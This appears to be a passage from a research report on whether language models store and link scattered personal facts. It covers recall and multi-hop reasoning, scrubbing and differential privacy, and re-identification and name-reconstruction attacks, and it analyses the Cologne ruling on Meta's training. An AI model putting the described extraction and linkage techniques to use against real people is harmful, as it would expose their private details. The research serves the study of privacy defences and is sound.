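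### Facts that larger models hold but miss

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to measure how often models store facts that they fail to recall. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original text up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without written reasoning. Models stored facts from little-read pages almost as often as facts from popular pages, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points. With reasoning, the models recalled 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

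So a large model has learned some of the obscure facts it appears not to know but has difficulty recalling them, which longer reasoning can partly overcome. Wikipedia is a favourable case, though, because developers tend to make sure their models learn it, and even a little-read article there is much more prominent than a page on a pump manufacturer's website.

Larger models also give more complete answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests whether models can give every documented answer to a question about an obscure fact on which sources differ. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so for 5.48% of the questions on average, and the best model with more than a trillion parameters did so for 52.38%. The gap is large, although it compares an average with a best result. The task partly resembles compiling a profile, because a model that recalls only one account gives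 its user a partial picture.

### Joining facts without writing out the steps

In the experiments on problems like Oda's, models that had to answer immediately had the most trouble recalling one fact to find another. The strongest models have quickly become better at this. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. The model must recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Greenblatt chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

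| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All models were at or near chance on four steps. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave the model more text to process before it answered. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro got 46% and 18%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong and acknowledges a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden. Opus 4 beat the newer Opus 4.5.

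By September 2026 the limit had moved again. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* informally compares two OpenAI models on 24 prompts, each run at least 20 times. One prompt asked the model to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then name the element with that atomic number. Astra was always right, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. When the prompt instead described Belgrade as the national capital furthest down the longest river through Einstein's birth city, Astra was right 20% of the time and Sol never was. The tester estimates Astra's limit at four or five steps and Sol's at two or three.

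The tester suggests Astra's architecture as one explanation, but only as a hypothesis. Astra is a looped transformer, which passes text through layers more than once, so it may have several chances to look up a fact. This would matter because, according to Balesni and colleagues, a model has to find the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. OpenAI instead credits the model's greater intelligence.

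Open models are improving too, but they combine facts in the prompt much better than facts from training. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on chains of Wikidata facts with reasoning switched off, using only chains whose individual facts the model knew. From memory, the models answered 37 to 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of those with four or more steps. When the facts were in the prompt, under invented names, they answered every two-step question correctly. GPT-6 Astra has gone further with facts in the prompt. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, it followed chains of up to ten links without an error, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%.

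*Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), a later part of the series that includes the invented biographies, reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-step question even when all the facts were in the prompt. An experiment that found no linking at that size would therefore be weak evidence about a larger model like Astra. The effects of size are also mixed. In *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), larger Pythia models memorized new facts faster than smaller ones but were slower, early in further training, to extend them correctly to related cases.

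All of the memory tests use widely available facts, such as Nobel Prize winners and atomic numbers. Greenblatt found that Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% when the questions used better-known facts. Balesni and colleagues found that their models could not combine two newly learned facts at all, and left open how this would change with model size. Nobody appears to have repeated their test on a model as capable as Astra.

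If recalling each fact and combining them succeed independently, the chance of a correct two-step answer is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times c$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances of recalling each fact and $c$ is the chance of combining them. Suppose a model recalls each of the minister's facts 90% of the time and combines them 60% of the time. It answers correctly 49% of the time. If it recalls each of Oda's facts 2% of the time, the result is 0.024%, or about 1 in 4,200 (all these figures are invented). Perfect combining would raise that only to 1 in 2,500. A larger model that tripled both recall rates would raise it ninefold, to about 1 in 460. Linking can therefore grow faster than recall of single facts while remaining very rare for someone with one page per fact.

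### What reaches the user of a commercial model

Badhe and colleagues describe a further filter in chat models, which learn from human feedback to hedge or decline when a question is obscure, because a wrong answer is penalized. Li estimates that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of what a model could otherwise answer. Nasr and colleagues show how large the effect can be by comparing ChatGPT with a related model without the conversational training. A developer can also loosen refusals in the next version without training on any new text about Oda.

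The curves for copying come from open models with at most 66 billion parameters, and extending them to current commercial systems would be guesswork. Companies with closed models do not disclose parameter counts. Li estimates the counts from how many rare facts a model knows, but the true count is likely to be anywhere from about a third of the estimate to three times it. These companies also do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count the documents that mention a person, the number that Kandpal and colleagues found to matter most.

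The best evidence on closed models therefore comes from Desai and colleagues' tests of author recognition, in which Claude Fable 5.2 often identified who wrote unpublished reviews and sometimes identified Reddit commenters who seldom posted. Nobody would have expected this from the results for Pythia or BLOOM. But the tests can't show how much of the improvement came from model size, more text by the same people or better reasoning.

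## What removing identifiers before training does

Developers can also protect people by removing names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details from text before training. This is called de-identification, or scrubbing, and developers including Meta cite it as a safeguard. It should work well when an identifier is the only link between documents. If two documents about Oda Krellin share only her name, a model trained on them without the name has nothing to connect them by. The protection depends on how many identifiers the scrubber finds and how much the remaining text reveals.

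### Finding the names

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) describe the usual scrubbing procedure in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*. A program trained on labelled examples marks text that looks like a name, a place or another identifier. Search patterns help find details with a regular format, such as email addresses. The scrubber then deletes each marked item or replaces it with a blank. With blanks, "Oda Krellin, payroll manager, 01632 960417" becomes "____, payroll manager, ____".

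Some scrubbers instead replace each name with its own code, used wherever the name occurs. This keeps the text readable but doesn't stop a model from linking documents. If "Person 4821" wins the race in the newsletter and "Person 4821" runs the payroll at Pellmore Pumps, a model can connect the two as easily as before. Lukas and colleagues warn that such codes make people easier to re-identify, and in their own experiments they replaced everything they scrubbed with the same blank.

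Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, measured how much Presidio, a widely used open-source scrubber from Microsoft, finds. They ran it on medical and legal conversations into which they had written the details of invented people. The rounded results were the same for both kinds of conversation:

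| Type of detail | Share that the scrubber masked | Share of masks that covered a real detail |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 100% |
| Names | 100% | 69% |
| Phone numbers | 99% | 99% |
| Dates | 100% | 13% |
| Places | 62% | 56% |

The scrubber caught every date only because it also masked medication doses and other numbers. Such errors make the trained model less useful. After fine-tuning on the scrubbed medical conversations, a model left placeholders in more than a third of the answers that called for personal details.

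Personal details are harder to detect in other kinds of text. Lukas and colleagues cite a detector that found 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers in clinical notes. In court cases, detectors found 84 to 93% of personal details when trained on hand-labelled examples and 77% otherwise.

A model can join two documents by name only if the name survives in both. If a detector misses a share $m$ of names and its errors are independent, the chance that a name survives in both is $m^2$. A detector that misses 23% of names would then leave Oda's name in both the newsletter and the company page about 5% of the time. Its errors probably aren't independent, since a detector that overlooks the surname Krellin on one page may well overlook it on another, so the true figure lies between 5% and 23%. The town appears in both the newsletter and the post about the slipway, and Presidio's miss rate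 of 38% gives a range of 14% to 38% for it.

### Training on scrubbed text

Lukas and colleagues then tested what a model leaks after training on scrubbed text. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities, with and without scrubbing, and with and without differential privacy, which adds noise during training. The table shows the results for a 774-million-parameter version fine-tuned on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

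| Test | No protection | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details recovered by free sampling | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Missing detail restored from the surrounding sentence | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Missing detail picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Telling training sentences from others (0.5 is chance) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

They left out details that the original GPT-2 could already produce, so the first column reflects what the model learned from the court cases. Both protections made the model worse at predicting unseen cases. Its perplexity rose from 9 to 14 with differential privacy and to 16 with scrubbing.

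The zeros for scrubbing may understate leakage, because Lukas and colleagues used the same detector to scrub the training text and to search the model's output for leaks. A name that the detector missed would have stayed in the training text, and if the model had repeated it, the detector would probably have missed it again. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that scrubbing can't fully prevent leakage.

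The last row matters more for linking. Its score of 0.82 is the probability that a randomly chosen training sentence looks more familiar to the model than a randomly chosen sentence from elsewhere. The model trained on scrubbed text had clearly learned a good deal about the text around the blanks. Scrubbing the company page would therefore keep Oda's name out of the model, but not necessarily the sentence about the payroll manager of Pellmore Pumps.

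### The details that slip through

A few missed identifiers can matter even in a large pool of text, because how easily a model reveals one person's details also depends on what it learns about other people. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into encyclopedia text, each once, and fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-2 on the result. They saved a copy of the model after every tenth of the training, prompted each copy with 25,000 short snippets of web text, and searched its output for the addresses.

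The model did not output some email addresses soon after seeing them, but did after further training on other text. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorized addresses. It depended on what the later text was, since the addresses they tested emerged in only 36% of trials on average when they repeated the later training with different text. The cause was mostly overlapping names. When they removed later passages that contained the names in an address, 167 of 177 such addresses did not emerge. If a scrubber had missed Oda's email address, later text about other people called Oda or Krellin might therefore lead the model to output it.

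Adding personal details also exposed people already in the data. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models, the first on a tenth of the addresses and each later one on a tenth more than the one before. The last model revealed up to 7.5 times more addresses from the original tenth than the first.

Removing some addresses from the training data can expose others. Researchers deleted every address they had managed to extract, retrained the model from the same starting point, and found that it now produced addresses that had not come out before. These had already been close to extractable. Five models retrained without any deletions exposed fewer new addresses, so chance variation between training runs doesn't explain the result. It took four rounds of deletion before the same prompts produced no more addresses.

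These findings have mixed implications for someone in Oda's position. Scrubbing nearly all addresses should make the few that remain harder to extract, if removing addresses has the opposite effect of adding them. But deleting only the addresses of people who object could expose the address of someone who did not. Borkar and colleagues tested only email addresses, which Presidio detects best, and only in fine-tuning, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The effects may differ for towns and names, which are less distinctive strings.

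### Adding noise to training

Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that including or leaving out any single record barely changes the probability of ending up with a given model. A fact about a person that appears in many records can still shape the model, because the guarantee covers only one record at a time.

In symbols, let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training text that differ by one record, $M$ the training procedure, and $O$ any set of possible results. The guarantee is

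$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that Google trained a 1-billion-parameter model entirely in this way. It used an $\varepsilon$ of 2, so one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about $e^2 \approx 7.4$, leaving $\delta$ aside. A record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If Oda's four documents fall into four different sequences, the limit for all four together is $e^{8}$, or about 3,000. This is a worst-case limit, not a prediction of leakage, but for somebody with dozens of pages it guarantees practically nothing. Google also counted repeated copies of a document as separate records, and drew some documents up to seven times.

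A developer can choose a larger unit of protection. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) protects whole documents when fine-tuning on Wikipedia, to represent cases in which each document is about a different person. This suits a collection of biographies, but it would treat Oda's race result, staff page and two posts as if they were about four different people. To protect her as one person, the developer would need to know which documents are about her, which would mean building the profile that training is supposed to avoid.

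Lukas and colleagues point out that differential privacy hides who contributed a text, but not whom the text is about. If several friends mention one woman's cancer diagnosis, the method hides whether any particular friend wrote about it, but the model may still learn the diagnosis. In their experiments, the unprotected model sometimes leaked details that occurred only once, but the protected model never did. The 3% that the protected model did leak must therefore have come from details that occurred more than once.

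In practice the noise probably protects Oda better than the formal guarantee implies. Google prompted its model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and found no case in which it reproduced the next 50, even approximately. But the model answered only 11% of questions correctly on a standard trivia test, compared with 40% for a Gemma 3 model of the same size. The two models learned from different text, so the noise may not explain the entire gap. Still, trivia questions often depend on facts that, like Oda's job, appear in few documents.

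### Which documents still point to Oda

Suppose that a scrubber works perfectly on names and phone numbers but leaves towns, employers and nicknames alone. The four documents then look like this:

| Document | What remains | Whom it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | The winner of a race, from Tarnwick | One person, for anyone who can look up the race |
| Company page | The payroll manager of Pellmore Pumps | One person |
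| Post about lupus | The whole post, signed greywren61 | Anyone with lupus |
| Post about the slipway | The whole post, signed greywren61 | About 40 rowers |

The forum posts are unchanged because Oda never used her name in them. Her nickname still links them to each other and to the later post about early rowing and the month-end payroll. It is unclear how often scrubbers recognize nicknames, and Furukawa and Oprea did not report a figure. If the scrubber also removed nicknames, towns and employers, the company page would describe only a payroll manager, but the later post would still describe someone who rows and runs a payroll.

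Such combinations can identify people: Lukas and colleagues cite estimates that sex, birth date and postal code together single out 63 to 87% of people in the United States. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how well scrubbing tools prevent such identification in *RAT-Bench*. They took characteristics such as occupation, state, birth date and marital status from US census records, added invented names and contact details, and had GPT-4.1 write conversations that mentioned some of these details. They ran the texts through 12 scrubbing tools and had GPT-4.1 guess the characteristics from what was left. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a name or other direct identifier, or if its correct guesses matched fewer than about five people in the country.

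After scrubbing, an average of 44% of people remained identifiable when the text gave their details in standard form, and 69% when it used slang or unusual formats. Scrubbing barely helped when the text only hinted at the details, leaving 28% identifiable compared with 32% without any tool. In a separate test, the texts stated nine indirect characteristics but no names or contact details, and Presidio left about 60% of people identifiable. Krčo and colleagues used only people whose characteristics already made them nearly unique, so the rates for ordinary text should be lower.

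A more careful tool has one language model rewrite the text repeatedly while a second model tries to identify the person. It cut re-identification from 100% to 2% when it had the exact list of characteristics to hide and the text stated them plainly. With Presidio's standard list, re-identification was 56%. A developer cleaning trillions of tokens can't know in advance that details such as a slipway or a payroll deadline belong on the list.

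### Tracing a scrubbed page to its original

Someone can also trace a scrubbed document back to the original that contains the names. Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, indexed every phrase of up to eight words in 13,759 European court cases. Of the eight-word phrases, 93% occurred in only one case. Anyone who can search the original cases can therefore often identify a redacted one by searching for a single eight-word phrase that survived redaction.

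Rewriting the text gives only limited protection. When a language model paraphrased the redacted court cases, about 60% of the phrases that pointed to a single original survived. Lison and Anderson's method, which gives the model a list of the rare phrases to change, removed nearly all of them. But when they targeted only single phrases, 43% of the links through combinations of up to three phrases remained, so they had to target the combinations as well. Even then, comparing texts by meaning instead of wording ranked the correct original first in the great majority of cases. Preventing that would have required deleting about half the words. Lison and Anderson consider matching by meaning a lesser danger because it requires access to the complete originals.

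For a model trained on web text, that access is less far-fetched. One data supplier may provide a scrubbed copy of Oda's company page, while an archive provides an untouched one. A model trained on both gets the same sentences with her name in one copy and a blank in the other. Similarly, a developer that scrubs its own users' posts may also train on other sites that quote them.

*R.R* (2025) uses the trained model to fill in such blanks. An attacker gives it a masked text, repeatedly has it write out the text without the masks, and collects the names it supplies. The attacker then ranks these names, partly by the probability the model assigned them before fine-tuning, so that names don't rank highly just because they are common. Unless the model learned the correct name from some unmasked text, it can only guess.

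### Joining documents without a name

Scrubbing plausibly prevents most joining by name. If it removes Oda Krellin's name from the newsletter and the company page, a model can't learn to list her town and job when someone types her name. Scrubbing would also make models worse at identifying who wrote unsigned text, because a model can only return a name or username that its training text connected with a person's writing.

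After identifiers are removed, a model could still connect documents because they describe the same unusual circumstances. Nobody appears to have measured this in a model trained on scrubbed text. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) warns that sensitive facts can still be recoverable through occupation, place and family relationships after names are removed, but it tested only notes that still contained names and leaves scrubbed notes to future work.

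Furukawa and Oprea come somewhat closer, although they used unscrubbed conversations and their prompts always included the person's name. They gave a fine-tuned model 50 guesses at the home city of each invented patient. Fine-tuning raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points when the prompt contained only the name, and by 14.6 points when it also contained the patient's own conversation with the personal details removed. The familiar format evidently helped as much as anything specific to the patient, because a generic passage about a headache, in the same format as the training data, produced a gain of 14.7 points.

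Models fine-tuned on unlabelled examples of two mixed functions did poorly, which also suggests that joining by context is hard. Selvam and Ghosh's invented people, whose posts often share no name, would allow a direct test. Researchers could scrub the posts, then train one model on the scrubbed posts and another on a version that swaps some of each person's posts with those of strangers. If the first model were better at predicting one half of a person's circumstances from the other half, it would have joined the posts by context.

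Even a successful join would not give the model Oda's name. It might learn only that a payroll manager in Tarnwick who rows has lupus. One of Oda's colleagues could ask the model about payroll managers who row there and immediately recognize Oda from the answer.

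## Claims that training involves no profiling

Companies cite scrubbing and other precautions when they deny that training builds profiles. Whether research on trained models can test such a denial depends on whether the denial is about the company's purpose, the model's contents or what users can get out of the model.

### What OpenAI and Meta deny

In its help article on how it develops ChatGPT, OpenAI denies using training data "to build profiles of individuals", to contact people or to personalize ads to them. The mention of contact and ads suggests that by "profiles" OpenAI means records a company keeps in order to approach people or sell to them. OpenAI's consumer page *Privacy that puts you in control* goes further, stating that "we don't build profiles from public data" and describing the models as built to "learn about the world, not about private individuals".

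In the help article, OpenAI acknowledges that its models' answers may include personal information about people who appear repeatedly on the public internet, such as public figures. It says that, as precautions, it leaves out websites that collect personal information and removes duplicate text. According to OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence*, the company also runs its own tool to find and mask personal information before training.

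A people-search site might list Oda Krellin's name, town, employer and relatives on one page. A model that repeated them would have copied a profile that somebody else compiled rather than linked the details itself. If OpenAI's filter reliably excludes sites that collect personal information, a model that knows several of her details is more likely to have learned them from separate pages.

Meta made a narrower denial in court, arguing that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into the same training set does not "combine" them in the legal sense.

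### An urgent case in Cologne

In March 2024, Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, that it wanted to train its language model on the data of adult European users. It postponed the plan after objections, then announced in April 2025 that training would begin on 27 May. Meta planned to use what people had posted publicly, including profile pictures, comments, reviews and activity in public groups, and also their interactions with its AI. On 12 May, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from using the public posts. The court heard the case on 22 May and rejected the application the next day (case 15 UKl 2/25).

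These were summary proceedings, in which a court reviews the facts and the law quickly and provisionally. Meta only had to show that its account of the facts was more likely to be true than not. The judges noted that they could not ask the European Commission for an opinion or refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. A full trial could therefore end differently.

Pesch also doubts the evidence. According to her two sources at the hearing, one of whom is involved on the plaintiff's side, the court relied on statements by a Meta manager that did not meet the formal requirements for an affirmation in lieu of an oath. German law backs such affirmations with criminal penalties. She stresses that she has no evidence the statements were false.

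### When posts count as combined

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how very large platforms, called gatekeepers, may use their market position. One rule forbids a gatekeeper to combine personal data from different core services unless the user consents. The dispute was about the word "combine", which neither the DMA nor the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines. Nobody disputed that Meta is a gatekeeper or that Facebook and Instagram are core services.

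Suppose Oda Krellin posts photos of her races on Instagram and answers customers of Pellmore Pumps on Facebook. If Meta matches the two accounts by her phone number and uses the joint record to choose advertisements for her, it has combined her data on any reading of the word. If it instead pools her posts from both services with billions of others and trains a model on them, it has merged two collections of data without matching her two accounts.

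The court held that only the first counts, and that Meta's plan did not include deliberately linking a user's data across the two services. Meta would only put partly de-identified and broken-up data into an unstructured training set, which the court called a "data silo".

The judges acknowledged that some German legal scholars take the opposite view, and that this view has some merit. Pooling data from several services gives a large platform an advantage, and the DMA aims to stop gatekeepers from exploiting such advantages. But the court regarded the DMA's list of prohibited practices as complete, and held that a practice can conflict with the list's purpose without being on it.

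The court gave three main reasons for reading the ban narrowly. First, the ban grew out of a case in which Germany's competition authority objected to Facebook combining user data across services for personalization. Second, an excerpt from a Commission decision of 23 April 2025 described combining as concerning data of the same person. Third, the DMA lets an individual user consent to the combination, which in the court's view makes sense only if the data belong to that user.

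The judges conceded that the excerpt did not show whether the Commission had intended a complete definition, that the English word "combining" fits both readings, and that EU lawmakers had apparently not been thinking of AI training.

The argument from consent is weaker than it looks, because a company that pools posts from millions of users can ask each of them and leave out anyone who declines. Meta offered something similar, a form that let users keep their public posts out of the training set.

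The Cologne judgment also leaves open whether training an AI model counts as "cross-use" of personal data, since the consumer association did not invoke the rule against it. Without consent, a gatekeeper may not cross-use personal data from a core service in another service that it provides separately. In their draft guidelines of October 2025, the EDPB and European Commission give as an example the one-time use of a person's likes, viewed content or session time from one service in another. On its face, the rule does not depend on anyone linking two records of the same person, so a company could comply with the ban on combining data and still break the ban on cross-use.

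### A risk that the court accepted

The second part of the case concerned the GDPR, which applies to companies of any size. Meta did not deny that it was processing personal data, and nobody disputed that its de-identification fell short of full anonymization. Meta relied on legitimate interest, a legal basis that allows a company to process data when necessary for its purpose, unless the interests of the people affected outweigh that purpose.

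The court described the technology in terms similar to OpenAI's, writing that an AI system is not an archive and usually consists only of parameters for calculating probabilities. But it accepted that training creates a legally relevant risk of "remembering", so that somebody could reconstruct personal data or the model could output it. It added that nobody can fully explain how large models work, that Meta can delete data from a trained model only to a limited extent, and that the training data would often include a great deal about single individuals.

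The court nevertheless found that these risks did not outweigh Meta's interest. The posts were already public, and anyone could find them with a search engine. Users could object or make their posts private, and Meta would remove some identifiers. The court also adopted an argument from the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, another German state, that information appearing only once will probably get lost in the mass of data and not reappear unchanged in a model's output.

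That the posts were public is a good answer to the worry that training will disclose a secret, but not to the worry that a model will link scattered facts about a person. Every page about Oda is public, but a model that inferred her illness by combining them would disclose something no one could learn from any single page.

The option to object also protects Oda less than it seems to. As the court acknowledged, an objection covers only the account of the person who makes it, and owners of institutional accounts can't object at all. Oda could keep her own race photos out of the training set, but if the rowing club and Pellmore Pumps had posted their pages on Facebook, she couldn't exclude those, and they are the documents that contain her name, town and job. Pesch reports that, according to Meta's own explanation of the objection form, Meta may still train on information about a person that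 others have shared publicly.

Sensitive data posed a harder problem because the GDPR generally prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice counts data as health data if somebody can infer a person's health from them by combination or deduction, even if the inference is wrong. The Cologne court accepted that Meta's training set would contain sensitive data. An exception covers what users have deliberately made public about themselves, but not what others post about them.

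For those other people, the court held that the prohibition takes effect only when the person asks for removal. It drew on a 2019 decision about search engines, and argued that a literal reading would make large-scale AI training impossible in the EU, which its lawmakers can't have wanted. It stated that a full trial would have to consider referring the question to the Court of Justice. In practice the rule puts a heavy burden on the person affected. If a friend has mentioned Oda's illness in a public post, Oda can ask for its removal only if she knows about the post.

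The court also excluded disinformation, manipulation and other harmful effects of the finished model from its assessment. It wrote that these were not yet foreseeable enough and that people could take separate legal action over them. Its ruling on training therefore does not establish that the model's output will be harmless.

### Critics and a defender

Pesch mainly objects to the logic of the ruling on combining. A practice may conflict with a rule's purpose without falling under the rule. That principle is a reason not to stretch a rule beyond its wording, but Pesch argues that the court used it to make the ban narrower than its wording. She cites Künstner's article *AI Training under the Radar of the DMA?* (2025) in support.

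The objection is strongest if "combine" ordinarily includes pooling. If the word is ambiguous, as the court thought, a judge would usually look at the law's purpose. Pesch argues that this purpose weighs against the court's reading, because the DMA should keep gatekeepers from turning accumulated personal data into a barrier against competitors, whatever the technology. But she adds that probably nobody, including Meta, knows whether social media posts will improve the model enough to affect the market.

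Pesch's account of the hearing suggests that the judges found the question closer than their judgment implies. The hearing lasted six hours, three of them on the DMA. Meta at first refused to hand over the unpublished Commission decision, then emailed an excerpt of less than two pages. After reading it, the judges said that the plan would clearly violate the ban on combining personal data, but the next day they decided the opposite. Pesch notes that such remarks don't bind a court and that judges may change their minds on complex matters. She also speculates about pressure not to obstruct European AI, but offers no direct evidence of it.

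Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025) defends the ruling, arguing that the DMA should prevent anti-competitive personalization, not restrict AI systems that learn from data in bulk. It also warns that a blanket ban on using personal data would make AI training in Europe virtually impossible.

The two accounts also disagree about the Commission decision of April 2025. Freshfields says the decision distinguishes between linking data user by user and using de-identified data for purposes such as AI training. Pesch says it doesn't elaborate on the scope of the ban, because it concerns Meta's "consent or pay" model for targeted advertising, which undoubtedly falls under the ban. The court, which had seen only the excerpt, concluded much less from the decision than Freshfields does.

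Each side has interests that may shape its view. Freshfields is a corporate law firm, and many of its likely clients would benefit from the ruling. It labels its briefing as attorney advertising and does not disclose in it whether the firm worked for Meta. Pesch is a law professor, and her account of the hearing relies partly on someone from the losing side. Her proposal that companies should first train models purely for research draws on her own academic work. Künstner's argument is about how to interpret the DMA, so it doesn't depend on what happened at the hearing.

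A second attempt to stop the training failed without a ruling on any of these points. In August 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed an application by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, finding that it had waited too long for the matter to be urgent.

### Two legal tests

Even if the Cologne court interpreted the DMA correctly, its ruling on combining data does not settle whether anyone is profiling. Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", such as analysing or predicting a person's work performance, finances, health, interests or movements. The consumer association did not base its case on this definition, and the court brought up user profiles to interpret the DMA.

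The tests differ in whom they bind and in what they require:

| | Combining (DMA) | Profiling (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Gatekeepers such as Meta | Anyone whose data processing falls under the GDPR |
| Must the data come from two services? | Yes | No |
| Must somebody evaluate the person? | No | Yes |
| Legal effect | The gatekeeper needs the user's consent | The GDPR's general rules apply, with extra limits on fully automated decisions |

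A chatbot that infers from one post that its author has lupus seems to be profiling, even though it combines no data. Meta would be combining data without profiling if it merged a user's Facebook friends with her Instagram followers and never analysed the result.

Training itself does not fit the definition of profiling well. The training program processes personal data automatically and makes predictions, but those predictions are about the next token and do not evaluate anyone.

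The argument that profiling occurs is much stronger once somebody uses the model. A user who asks about Oda's health may receive an automated prediction about a person's health, which is one of the definition's examples. Whether the company or the user is then responsible is a separate question. OpenAI could therefore be right that it does not profile people when it trains a model, even if the finished product sometimes does what the definition describes.

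Purpose matters even less for sensitive data. Draft guidelines from the EDPB and European Commission cite Court of Justice decisions under which the special rules for such data apply whether or not the company was looking for it. A company accused of breaking those rules therefore gains little by saying it never intended to find out, for example, who is ill.

### What the regulators hold

European regulators broadly agree that training on personal data falls under the GDPR, but have disagreed about whether the finished model stores personal data. If it doesn't, as the Hamburg regulator's 2024 paper holds, a company still has to justify how it trains, but people can't demand access to the model's parameters or have them corrected. Their rights cover only what users type in and what the product answers.

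Under EDPB Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, a developer can treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that somebody could extract the data of people in the training text, or that users could obtain such data through their questions, deliberately or not. The assessment has to consider all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use, and the developer's intention plays no part in it. Extraction and association tests measure roughly these two probabilities, so the legal question is partly an experimental one.

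The EDPB also accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training. The Cologne court relied on this, and so did the Hamburg commissioner at the hearing. The judgment records his opinion that training on user data was necessary in principle, though he had doubts about especially intrusive data such as credit card numbers and vehicle number plates.

None of this contradicts his authority's 2024 paper, because it concerns training and not the finished model. The evidence that he gave up the earlier view comes from Pesch's two sources. She reports that the official minutes cover the whole hearing in three pages and record that he made a statement, but not what he said. According to the same sources, he announced he would start an urgent procedure to stop Meta in Germany. He dropped the plan on 27 May, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position. The Irish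 regulator had let the training go ahead and asked Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its precautions worked.

The draft guidelines of October 2025 are the closest thing to official guidance on the word "combine". Their examples involve gathering data about one user's interests or behaviour from different services to personalize content. The examples fit the Cologne court's reading, but they can't show that pooling data for other purposes falls outside the ban.

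The final guidelines on the relationship between the DMA and GDPR had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. The European Commission (2026) said in March that it expected to adopt them in the last quarter of the year, and a spokesperson said the same in May, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026). Pliauškaitė's December 3 survey of EU digital policy in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* does not mention them. The EDPB adopted final guidelines in September 2026, but those concern the Digital Services Act.

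### Intent, stored links and output

The claims in this debate describe different things, so different kinds of evidence bear on them.

| Claim | What it describes | Evidence that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not build profiles | Purpose | Internal documents and testimony |
| OpenAI's models keep no copies of training text | The model's contents | Extraction tests |
| Meta does not deliberately link one user's posts (Cologne court) | Purpose and preparation of the data | Internal documents and inspection of the training set |
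| Information that appears once gets lost (Cologne court) | The model's contents and output | Tests that vary repetition and model size |
| Models contain no personal data (Hamburg, 2024) | The model's contents | Extraction and association tests |

No experiment contradicts OpenAI's and Meta's claims about their purposes. However, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the right author for 22% of the unpublished conference reviews that Desai and colleagues gave it. OpenAI can truthfully deny that it built profiles of the reviewers, but the result is hard to reconcile with its description of its models as learning about the world and not about private individuals.

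The reviewers were researchers who sign their publications, so OpenAI might reply that they are not private individuals as it uses the term. The evidence on ordinary people is more favorable to the company. In Staufer and Morehouse's audit, GPT-4o gave the right occupation for only 2 of the 30 Europeans who tested it on theirs.

OpenAI's statement that its models keep no copies of their training text is true in the sense that a model contains no text files. The help article compares ChatGPT to a teacher who explains ideas without having memorized the books. This comparison could mislead readers into thinking that a model can't reproduce its training text, but Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages of it from ChatGPT. OpenAI evidently knows of the problem, because it says in the same article that it removes duplicates to reduce the risk of repeating training data.

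The Cologne court's point about deliberate links is also true, but Meta's model may still link Oda's posts, depending on what the training set retains. Freshfields lists "tokenised" data among the safeguards, but every language model processes text as tokens. If "broken-up" meant only "tokenised", the model would still receive the tokens in their original order, and nothing would be separated.

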